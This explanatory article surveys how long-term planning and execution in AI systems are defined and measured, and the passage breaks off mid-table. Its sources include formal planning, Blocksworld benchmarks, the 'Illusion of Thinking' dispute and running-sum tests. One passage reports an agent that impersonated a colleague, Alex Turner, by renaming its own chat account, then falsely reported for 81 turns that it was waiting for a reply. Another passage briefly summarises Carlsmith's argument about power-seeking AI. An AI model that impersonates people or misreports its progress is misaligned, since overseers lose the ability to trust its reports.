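# Long-term planning and execution in AI systems: how these general capabilities are defined and measured

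## What long-term planning and execution mean

In artificial intelligence, long-term planning and execution is a system's ability to plan many actions towards a distant goal and carry them out, changing the plan when its assumptions turn out to be wrong. People use the same ability to build a bridge, run an election campaign or open a shop. Because it is useful for almost any goal in almost any field, it is harder to define and measure than a specialized skill such as chess or translation.

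Computer scientists have long written planning programs for robots and unmanned vehicles. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and which developers now connect to tools for browsing, running code or sending messages. A model that uses such tools and chooses one action after another is called an agent. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which the agent acts is called its harness. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on such software, the length of the tasks that agents can complete increasingly determines how much work people can delegate to them. Writers on AI safety are also interested in the ability to complete long tasks, because an agent could use it for harmful ends.

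### A planning problem written out

The standard formal account of planning describes a world that can be in different states. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) defines a classical planning task as a triple (Σ, s₀, G). The domain Σ = (S, A, γ) consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions and a transition function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. The task begins in state s₀, and G is the set of goal states. A plan is a finite sequence of actions π = a₁; …; aₙ that leads from s₀ to a goal state, so that γ(s₀, π) ∈ G.

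Suppose a woman with 60,000 euros wants to open a shop within 52 weeks, and her bank balance must never fall below zero. A state then consists of the week, the balance, and whether she has a lease, a permit, finished premises and stock. In s₀ the week is 0, the balance is 60,000 euros, and she has none of the other four. She can choose from five actions.

| Action | What must already hold | Weeks | Cost in euros |
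|---|---|---|---|
| Find premises and sign a lease | money for the deposit | 6 | 10,000, then rent of 250 a week |
| Apply for a permit | a lease | 10 | 1,000 |
| Refit the premises | a permit | 8 | 25,000 |
| Order stock | finished premises | 4 | 15,000 |
| Open the doors | stock on the shelves | 0 | 0 |

In this order the actions open the shop in week 28, at a cost of 56,500 euros, of which 5,500 is rent.

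When she plans, she considers where the actions lead. Suppose the landlord offers her a year's rent for 10,000 euros, paid in advance, instead of 13,000 in weekly payments. Accepting would save her 3,000 euros, but in week 24 she would have only 14,000 of the 15,000 she needs for stock, so the shop would not open. Nau's lecture slides *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025) describe planning as prediction plus search. A model predicts what each action will do, and a search runs over the predicted states.

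Execution is when she signs, pays, and checks that the builders have done what their invoice lists. In week 16 the authority refuses the permit because the drawings show only one exit. The state she observes now differs from the one predicted in her plan, and the refit cannot start without a permit. Replanning means searching again from her actual state for a way to reach the same goal, whereas resubmitting the old drawings would only be a retry. New drawings take two weeks and a second application takes ten more. The refit and the stock then bring her to week 40, still within the year. But the extra rent and the second fee come to 4,000 euros, and she had only 3,500 to spare, so the new plan must also include a smaller stock order.

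When a problem has no goal state, the planner can instead choose actions that maximize a sum of rewards, Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) for t from 0 to H − 1, where H is the horizon. Changing the horizon can change which plan is best, even if nothing about the shop changes. If the owner counts only income and spending in the first 26 weeks, every plan that includes a lease loses money, and the best plan is to do nothing. Over five years, the same lease may be profitable. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) shows that a goal can also be expressed this way, as a cost of zero in the goal states and infinity everywhere else, with a horizon that runs until the system reaches the goal.

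A horizon also has to be measured in some unit. The shop is 5 actions away, or 28 weeks, or perhaps several hundred hours of the owner's working time. Evaluators use all three units, and a task that is longer in one may not be longer in another. The research organisation METR's "time horizon", the figure newspapers most often report, is measured in the working time of skilled humans.

Real problems quickly become too large for the table. Forty yes-or-no facts allow for more than a trillion states (2⁴⁰), so a planner cannot list them all and must exploit regularities in how actions change the world. Actions also have uncertain results. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) handles this by letting one action lead to several possible states and by redefining a plan as a function from the history so far to the next action. For example, a plan can call for refitting if the permit arrives and redrawing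 if it is refused. Carrying out such a plan traces one path through a tree of possible histories.

### Why execution is a problem of its own

In the textbook tradition, planning is only one part of acting well. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, in *Automated Planning and Acting*, define planning as choosing and organising the actions that can achieve a given objective, and argue that it is seldom enough. In one of their examples, a robot has to bring an object to another room, and its plan includes the step "open door". The robot cannot work out the details of that step until it stands before the door and perceives what kind it is. In another, a hotel guest walking back to his room after breakfast takes the stairs because the elevator is on another floor, then turns round when he notices that he has left his key on the table. The errand was too simple to need a plan, but he monitored what he was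 doing and changed course twice.

Some designers remove the problem by engineering the surroundings. Nau's slides show warehouse robots that follow bar-code stickers on the floor, so carrying out an action requires no further reasoning. Outside such places, according to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), the usual description of an action by its preconditions and effects is often too abstract to act on, and an open, changing environment requires different ways of gathering information and making decisions from those used in planning. The table above is too abstract in the same way, since it lists "Refit the premises" as a single step when the work involves eight weeks of phone calls.

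A planner therefore has to decide how much to settle in advance. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, arranges existing methods on a spectrum, from committing to a full plan before the first action to planning a single step, observing, and planning again. It finds that a method's place on this spectrum depends more on how uncertain its environment is than on how sophisticated its model is. An early plan keeps the actions consistent but fails when something unforeseen happens, while step-by-step planning handles surprises better but uses more computation. In one experiment the survey covers, on well-defined data tasks, agents that made a full plan and replanned only when necessary matched the accuracy of step-by-step agents while using a half to a third as much text. This gives some reason to doubt that the step-by-step approach is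 the safe default many developers take it to be.

### The definition by Shevlane and colleagues, clause by clause

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes planning as a general ability, rather than a formal problem, in its list of dangerous capabilities. Its description of "long-horizon planning" covers a model that can make plans of many interdependent steps, in many domains, adapt them to obstacles and adversaries, and do so in new settings without relying heavily on trial and error. The column is headed "Could include", so these are typical features, and a model might have only some of them.

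The clause on steps covers plans that unfold over long time horizons, with an alternative in brackets, "or at least involving many interdependent steps". A plan can therefore qualify without taking a long time, provided it has many steps that depend on one another. Answering two hundred unrelated letters takes at least two hundred actions, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. When each step depends on the one before, a mistake spoils the steps that follow. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its errors are independent and it repairs none of them, it completes a hundred-step chain only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

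Testing this clause requires tasks whose shortest solution the evaluator knows. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, call the smallest number of effective actions a task requires its "intrinsic horizon". In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars has an intrinsic horizon of 8, however many actions an agent actually takes. They lengthen tasks in two ways, by inserting necessary steps between existing ones and by bundling separate tasks into one assignment. Bundling does require the agent to keep track of several goals and check that one job has not disturbed another, but it is the weaker test of interdependence because most of the added steps do not depend on each other.

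To test planning "within and across many domains", evaluators have to tell weak planning apart from missing knowledge. An agent that fails to open a pharmacy may plan badly, or it may not know the rules for storing medicines. Short tasks that require the same knowledge but no planning would serve as a control. Step counts are also not comparable across domains. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent controlling a robot arm can fail completely at three steps in a row, while web agents stay reliable at similar counts. Planning across domains needs its own tasks, in which one plan has to combine law, money and building work, because separate scores for each domain do not show whether a system can plan across them.

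Adaptation can be observed only when something goes wrong during a run. The evaluator must therefore disturb the task after the agent has committed to a plan, without announcing the disturbance in the instructions, and compare the outcome with undisturbed runs. Shevlane and colleagues specify that the agent should adapt "sensibly", so an agent that abandons a sound plan at the first delay also adapts badly. Adversaries are harder to adapt to than an obstacle that stays the same, such as a refused permit, because they react to what the agent does. A rival who wants the same premises, for example, will answer each bid with another. Testing adaptation to adversaries therefore requires a second player, human or artificial, who can react in ways a fixed script of mishaps cannot.

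The last two demands, novel settings and little trial and error, are in tension. To show that an ability carries over to new settings, evaluators need tasks that no solution in the model's training text resembles. This is difficult to establish for models trained on much of the internet, so evaluators resort to unpublished tasks or newly invented rules. To show that the model does not depend on trial and error, they have to count attempts and penalize mistakes or make them irreversible, because a program that may restart a thousand times can find a solution by chance, without foresight. Yet when the rules of a world are unknown, a model can learn γ only by trying things out. The word "heavily" allows for this exploration. A fair test would separate actions that gather information from repeated attempts at the goal, and would compare the number of each with the number people need.

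The definition covers only making and adapting plans, and does not require the model to carry them out.

### Carlsmith's "agentic planning"

The earlier concept of agentic planning includes execution. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the argument that advanced AI systems might seek power over people because power helps with almost any objective. The argument requires systems that act with a view to consequences, so Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Such a planner represents how its actions cause outcomes and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its own criteria. A system qualifies, whatever its inner mechanism, if it fits this pattern closely enough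 that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming the pattern holds.

Carlsmith's definition leaves out much that Shevlane and colleagues include. The objectives need not be long-term, the planning need not be continuous, and the system may have very few actions available. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board or video game to choose its moves, qualifies. It would not meet Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 definition, which requires planning in many domains. By contrast, a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, and revises it sensibly when the customer reports a refused permit, has much of what Shevlane and colleagues describe. But Carlsmith explicitly excludes systems that generate plans without doing so to promote their own objectives. He had in mind GPT-3, a language model that only continued text. Developers have since put language models into harnesses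 that carry out the steps of a plan, so whether the exclusion applies now often depends on the set-up around a model as well as the model itself.

The two definitions also differ in how easily they can be checked. An evaluator can watch and score how a system makes and adapts a plan, as Shevlane and colleagues require. Carlsmith allows that it may not be easy to tell whether a system is an agentic planner at all. He leaves the question open for AlphaStar, a program that carried out long, flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft and may have either weighed distant consequences or learned habits that looked the same. Long-term planning *and execution* draws on both definitions, taking the requirements for length, breadth and adaptation from Shevlane and colleagues and the requirement that the system act on its plan from Carlsmith.

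### What the ability is not

Three similar-sounding terms cause much of the confusion in this field, and Chen and colleagues distinguish them by what each describes. A task is "long-horizon" if it takes many decisions or actions in sequence to complete. A model is "long-context" if it can attend to many tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, at once. A whole system has "long-term memory" if information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

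Each can occur without the others. A model that reads a thousand-page lease and answers a single question about it uses a long context for a short task. A shopping assistant that has stored a customer's shoe size for years has long-term memory but may never have faced a task of more than three steps. Conversely, a model with a short context could manage the whole shop project if its harness kept condensing the history into notes, though the notes might lose the remark about the second exit. A long task does require what Chen and colleagues call coherence, meaning that the actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. *LongHorizon-Harness* likewise attributes the difficulty to sustaining progress across interdependent actions, not to any individual step.

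Autonomy is also distinct from planning. Ghallab and colleagues give the examples of a vending machine and a driverless train, which work without an operator but do not deliberate, because their designers decided in advance how they should behave and limited the situations they can encounter. The need for planning grows when a system both works alone and faces varied tasks and surroundings. An agent that runs unattended for a week may therefore not have shown that it can plan, since it may have encountered nothing unusual.

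A long run does not prove that the task was long. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some program code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. They estimate that repeated failure can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so the length of a run often reflects error. They count a task as long-horizon only if its outcome depends materially on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering over repeated interactions, regardless of the number of steps. A recipe with five hundred steps can meet this criterion but leave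 nothing to plan, so success on it is evidence only about execution.

### Capability, propensity, and general and narrow abilities

A capability is what a system can do when it is well prompted, well equipped and trying. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), drawing on Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), defines a system as having the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, since a poor prompt or a missing tool may explain the failure. Evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance, a process they call elicitation.

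*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's propensities, which are what it tends to do when it is free to choose, from its capabilities, which are what it can do. Propensities can distort a measurement of capability. In experiments for *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar capabilities performed predictably differently because they differed in traits such as risk aversion. An agent that avoids every large payment will never open the shop, however well it can plan. Goal-directedness is how fully a system uses its abilities towards a given goal, and researchers measure it separately.

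A general capability, such as reading, browsing the internet or planning, is useful for almost any goal in almost any domain, harmful or not. For example, a shop owner, a relief organisation and a gang of thieves all need to plan.

A narrow dangerous capability is tied to one kind of harm, such as breaking into computer systems or building weapons. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says that tests for such a capability measure what a model can enable a particular actor, or sometimes the model itself, to accomplish. Shevlane and colleagues list long-horizon planning in the same table as these narrow capabilities, although they leave out many other capabilities as merely "generically useful".

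### What makes a goal ambitious

Opening two hundred shops across a country in ten years, against a chain that already holds the best sites, is an ambitious goal, whereas opening one shop in a year is modest. The ambitious goal takes more steps, and its longer timespan means that mistakes can take years to show. A badly chosen region may look fine until its third year, when dozens of later decisions already depend on it. Because of the larger scale, parts of the plan also run at the same time and draw on the same money, and the planner must work through other people, who have plans of their own.

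When a plan faces resistance from a rival, as in a market, the result of each action depends on what the rival does next, and the rival will look for the most damaging reply. No fixed sequence of actions is safe, so the plan has to include a response to each possible reply.

Finally, an ambitious goal has no established method for reaching it. There are many guides to opening a single shop, and a language model may have been trained on hundreds of them, so a good plan from it could be largely recall. When nobody has done the thing before, the planner must work out for itself which actions are possible and what they lead to. Harmful goals can be ambitious too. Shevlane and colleagues note that causing harm on a very large scale is not normally easy, and that even determined terrorist groups with ample resources often fail to do it.

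## Puzzle tests of making a plan

Puzzles make it easier to tell weak planning from missing knowledge, because the prompt contains the complete rules. A short program can also check a model's plan. The first results with language models were so poor that several researchers concluded the models could not plan. The best recent models match specialized planning software on some of the same kinds of puzzle.

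### A three-block problem

Blocksworld consists of a table, some lettered blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand has four actions, which *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists as pick up, put down, stack and unstack, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the kinds of facts that can hold and the actions, and another gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. Lifting block x off block y looks like this:

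```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

Suppose block C stands on A, and B stands next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Step | Action | What must already hold | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
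| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, hand empty | hand holds C; A and B clear |
| 2 | Put down C | hand holds C | all three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand empty | hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | hand holds B, C clear | B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand empty | hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | hand holds A, B clear | A on B, B on C |

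The two parts of the goal interfere with each other. A planner that puts A on B first must take A off again before it can move B, and one that starts by putting B on C leaves A under both B and C. Either approach lengthens the plan from 6 actions to 10.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, describe a typical validator, the program that checks a plan. It simulates the blocks and checks that every line is a well-formed action, that each action's preconditions hold in the state the earlier actions produced, and that the goal holds at the end. If a model leaves out step 2 above, the validator rejects step 3 because the hand is still holding C. Scoring is exact because the validator computes states instead of comparing the text with a reference answer. A needlessly long ten-action plan still passes, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect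 the score. But the score is only pass or fail, so a 500-line plan with one wrong line scores the same as nonsense.

### From PlanBench to parity with planning software

Early claims that language models could plan rested mostly on everyday tasks, for which a model might just retrieve a plan it had read. To distinguish planning from retrieval, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the kinds of domains used in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Even the best models of the time fell well short at producing plans, although the problems were small. The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench have at most 5 blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). In February 2025, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities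 in off-the-shelf LLMs* reported that models still struggled to generate PDDL plans.

Early language models did even worse on disguised puzzles, in which meaningless strings replace words such as "stack" and "clear" but the preconditions and effects stay the same. They failed almost completely, which suggested that they had relied on familiar words. The disguise doesn't affect a planning program, which uses only the preconditions and effects.

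Debnath and colleagues measured this effect in stages, using an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, and the same 40 Blocksworld tasks each time. The model solved 67.5% of the tasks with ordinary names. Its success rate fell to 62.5% with a quarter of the names disguised, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. The model never refused a task, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. Forty tasks are too few to compare neighbouring stages, but the overall fall is large.

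Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave newer models a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains, including Blocksworld problems with 5 to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The planning programs had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
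|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead over the best planning program is too small to mean much. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 disguised Blocksworld tasks but only 35 of the same tasks with ordinary names, so chance can apparently shift the score in a single domain by several tasks. The models' performance also varies by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, where the best planning program solved 38. In a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, it solved 16, while LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues observe that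 the models do particularly well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions.

A model might also recognise a puzzle despite the disguise. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. Disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been mainly in the domains it did not recognise, so the model does more on disguised tasks than recall familiar puzzles.

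In Blocksworld, the model often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up. This method, which also solves the three-block problem above, never needs more than four actions per block. It requires carefully keeping track of the blocks but little foresight, so the plans are less impressive than their length suggests. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that planning programs keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest one. The programs also use far less computing power. They often finish within seconds on one processor core, while a large language model needs a cluster of specialized chips.

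Demanding the shortest plan makes the recipe insufficient. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a study from Google DeepMind of Google's own Gemini 3 Pro, used towers in which certain target blocks lie under others. The model has to dig the targets out and stack them in a new tower. Clearing away a covering block takes two actions, and so does placing each target after the lowest. If T is the set of targets and depth(b) the number of blocks on top of target b, the shortest plan has

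C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

actions, where the sum runs over all b in T. Three targets under 4, 2 and 5 blocks need 26.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for instances with more than 100 targets, while the planning program LAMA began to fail or write longer plans at around 25. A second planning program, which guarantees shortest plans, solved none within its 60-second limit. When Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the task as an abstract graph problem, without towers or a table, Gemini still found shortest plans, but it failed occasionally from around 90 targets and consistently after 150.

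These tasks have a simple best procedure, though, because each target is in its own tower and digging one out never disturbs another. When Bohnet and colleagues put two targets in each tower, the model still produced valid plans about 58% of the time, but those plans were 25–35% longer than necessary. It found a shortest plan in only 10% of instances, compared with 21% in the original version. That 21% is hard to reconcile with their statement that the model's successful plans are strictly optimal. The drop in shortest plans suggests that the model has learned an efficient procedure for one type of problem and uses a worse one when digging out one target can disturb another.

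### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Measured by how far puzzles can grow before a model fails, the picture in 2025 looked much bleaker. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They compared some of these with ordinary versions of the same models. The four puzzles had fixed rules and adjustable size:

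- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places along a line.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present.
- The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

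Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, taking 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room to write much more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

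Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the test included such cases and marked models as failing them. Lawsen also argued that long answers run into output limits, since a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks, at about ten tokens per move, would not fit into 64,000 tokens. Several models succeeded almost every time when asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of moves, although Lawsen ran few trials.

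The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. The one about output limits is weaker, because most models failed before they reached 9 disks. An 8-disk solution has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens, a small part of the budget. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Some outputs did include a note that the list was being cut short. The program is limited evidence of planning, since a model could have recalled the Tower of Hanoi solution from one of the many textbooks that contain it.

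Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to struggle at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue began to struggle at 4 disks. In most of those runs, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, which looks more like a lack of direction than a mistake in execution.

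On solvable cases of River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which required up to 200 correct moves. It did worst with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three. The number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty because in a boat for four, one pair can ferry all the others over, one pair at a time, whereas the smaller boat leaves very few workable sequences. Impossible cases don't fully explain the original results, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

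The Tower of Hanoi is a questionable test of planning. Once a player knows the method, each move follows from the position without any search, so a long solution mainly tests whether the model can avoid mistakes over many moves. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that failures on such repetitive tasks come from small errors that accumulate, rather than from a collapse of reasoning.

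Newer models show the same pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, ran nine puzzles on models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and report abrupt drops in accuracy beyond a certain puzzle size. They take this as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. That inference is doubtful for the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, steady error rate would make accuracy appear to fall suddenly. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that the accuracy of two frontier models collapsed on deep circuit problems without tools but fell much less when they could run code. The result with tools is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know what a system can do when well equipped.

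### When the best-looking next step is a trap

An agent can also fail by choosing its actions one at a time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, which scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the highest-scoring one.

Suppose an agent can go left or right and then has one more step.

| First action | Reward now | Reward on the next step | Total |
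|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Right | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The greedy agent compares 5 with 1 and goes left, which puts the 10 out of reach, so it ends with 5. It would make the same choice if the 10 were 1,000, so there is no limit to how much a greedy policy can lose. The landlord's offer in the shop example was a similar trap.

Beam search, a common remedy, keeps the few best-looking partial plans instead of just one, but this does not solve the problem. If it kept two, it would retain "right" in this example. But if a third action gave a reward of 4 now and nothing later, beam search would drop "right" before the agent saw the reward of 10. Wang and colleagues prove that however many partial plans beam search keeps, it fails this way in some environment.

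Looking one step further solves this example, since the agent then compares 5 with 11. But the agent still misses any reward that comes after the steps it looks at. If going right gave rewards of 1, then 0, then 10, an agent that added up two steps would compare 5 with 1 and go left again.

According to Wang and colleagues, coherent planning over many steps has three requirements. The agent must evaluate the future explicitly by simulating where its actions lead. It must pass value backwards, so that a later reward changes the value of the action that made it possible. In the example, this raises the value of going right from 1 to 11. The agent must also limit its commitment by taking only the next action and then planning again from wherever it ends up.

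Their method, FLARE, combines all three through Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from game-playing programs. A language model proposes a few actions, and FLARE simulates what follows, three steps deep by default. A language model then compares the simulated paths and scores them, and each score goes back to every action on its path. To decide which action a to explore next from state s, FLARE picks the one with the highest value of

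Q(s, a) + c·√(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)).

Here Q(s, a) combines the scores of the paths that went through action a. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited state s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a in that state. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. When the search ends, the agent takes the action with the highest Q and searches again.

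Most of the experiments used questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Wang and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied only how it chose links. Average accuracy on the hardest of three question sets, across four models and two agent designs, was 59.8% with step-by-step choice, 63.3% with beam search, 66.5% with simple lookahead and 71.8% with FLARE.

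They also built traps into the first decision. The step-by-step agent chose the trap in 55.6% of cases, beam search in 71.9% and FLARE in 17.8%. After a first mistake, the step-by-step agent recovered 5.4% of the time and FLARE 29.7%. In a further experiment, they set the first action for every strategy, and all the strategies performed equally well after a correct action and failed after the trap. Much of the difference between the strategies therefore came from the first decision.

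The evidence for lookahead in these tasks is good, but it doesn't show that reasoning is not planning. The proofs are about greedy policies, and applying them to language models assumes that the models' reasoning is greedy. A model with room to write can work through several possible futures before it acts, and Bohnet and colleagues found signs that Gemini simulates moves this way in its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested the fact networks on LLaMA 3.1 and versions of GPT-4o, which date from 2024 and were not trained to reason at length.

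The FLARE paper's own results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, also support a milder conclusion. A standard step-by-step agent succeeded in 61.3% of the tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success over many attempts, reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. Training can apparently provide much of the benefit of explicit lookahead, at least on tasks like those used in training.

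### What puzzles leave out

A Blocksworld prompt lists every block, so the planner never has to find anything out. The shop owner, however, doesn't know how strict the permit office is or what her competitors intend, and she may have to spend time and money to learn it. Evaluators have turned to simulated businesses and unfamiliar games to test planning when information is hidden like this and feedback comes late.

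The goal of a puzzle also stays the same throughout, whereas the shop owner's goal can change. If her bank withdraws half her loan in week 20, she may have to settle for a market stall and decide which parts of the old plan are still useful. In most of these tests, nothing goes wrong along the way either, because the model writes its whole plan before any block moves. The tests therefore don't measure whether a planner can adapt to unexpected obstacles and adversaries, which Shevlane and colleagues' definition requires.

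The puzzles also lack real delay. The reward of 10 in the two-step example comes late, but a planner can compute it from the rules at the start. A real shop's results come in months later, and an owner with weak sales can't be sure whether the location, the prices or the season is to blame. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning, and that it may not be possible to check each step so exactly in less structured domains.

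## Tests of carrying out a plan that is given

A model may make a wrong move in a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle because it had no plan or because it made a mistake in carrying out a good one. To separate the two, researchers give the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs, so that only the execution can go wrong. Language models have done surprisingly poorly on these tests, even when each step is trivial.

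### The running-sum test

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words serve as the plan because they determine what to look up and in what order, and the dictionary supplies the knowledge. The last column below shows the totals if a model makes one mistake, on turn 2, and then adds correctly.

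| Turn | Word | Number | Correct total | Total after one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 58 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −6 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −38 |

Sinha and colleagues score this run in two ways. Turn accuracy counts turns 3 and 4 as correct because the model changed the previous total by the right amount. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, so this run counts as a failure from turn 2 onwards. The horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy drops below a chosen level, usually 50%.

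The first test covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge that the small models lacked.

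Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. They did worse when they had to keep a total, and worse still when they also had to look up numbers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could keep a counter that goes up by one each turn. How far a model gets therefore depends on both the number of updates and how demanding each one is.

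Reasoning before answering made a much larger difference than model size. Sinha and colleagues put all the words into a single turn and searched for the longest list that a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model got beyond six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, handled over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models are from 2025, and the figures are rough because each frontier model had only 20 to 50 runs.

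In principle, a model could add a whole list in parallel rather than step by step. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which computer scientists generally believe a model cannot shorten in this way. The models could not multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but they got much further with it.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It completes H steps without error with probability p × p × … × p = pᴴ. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms:

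H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
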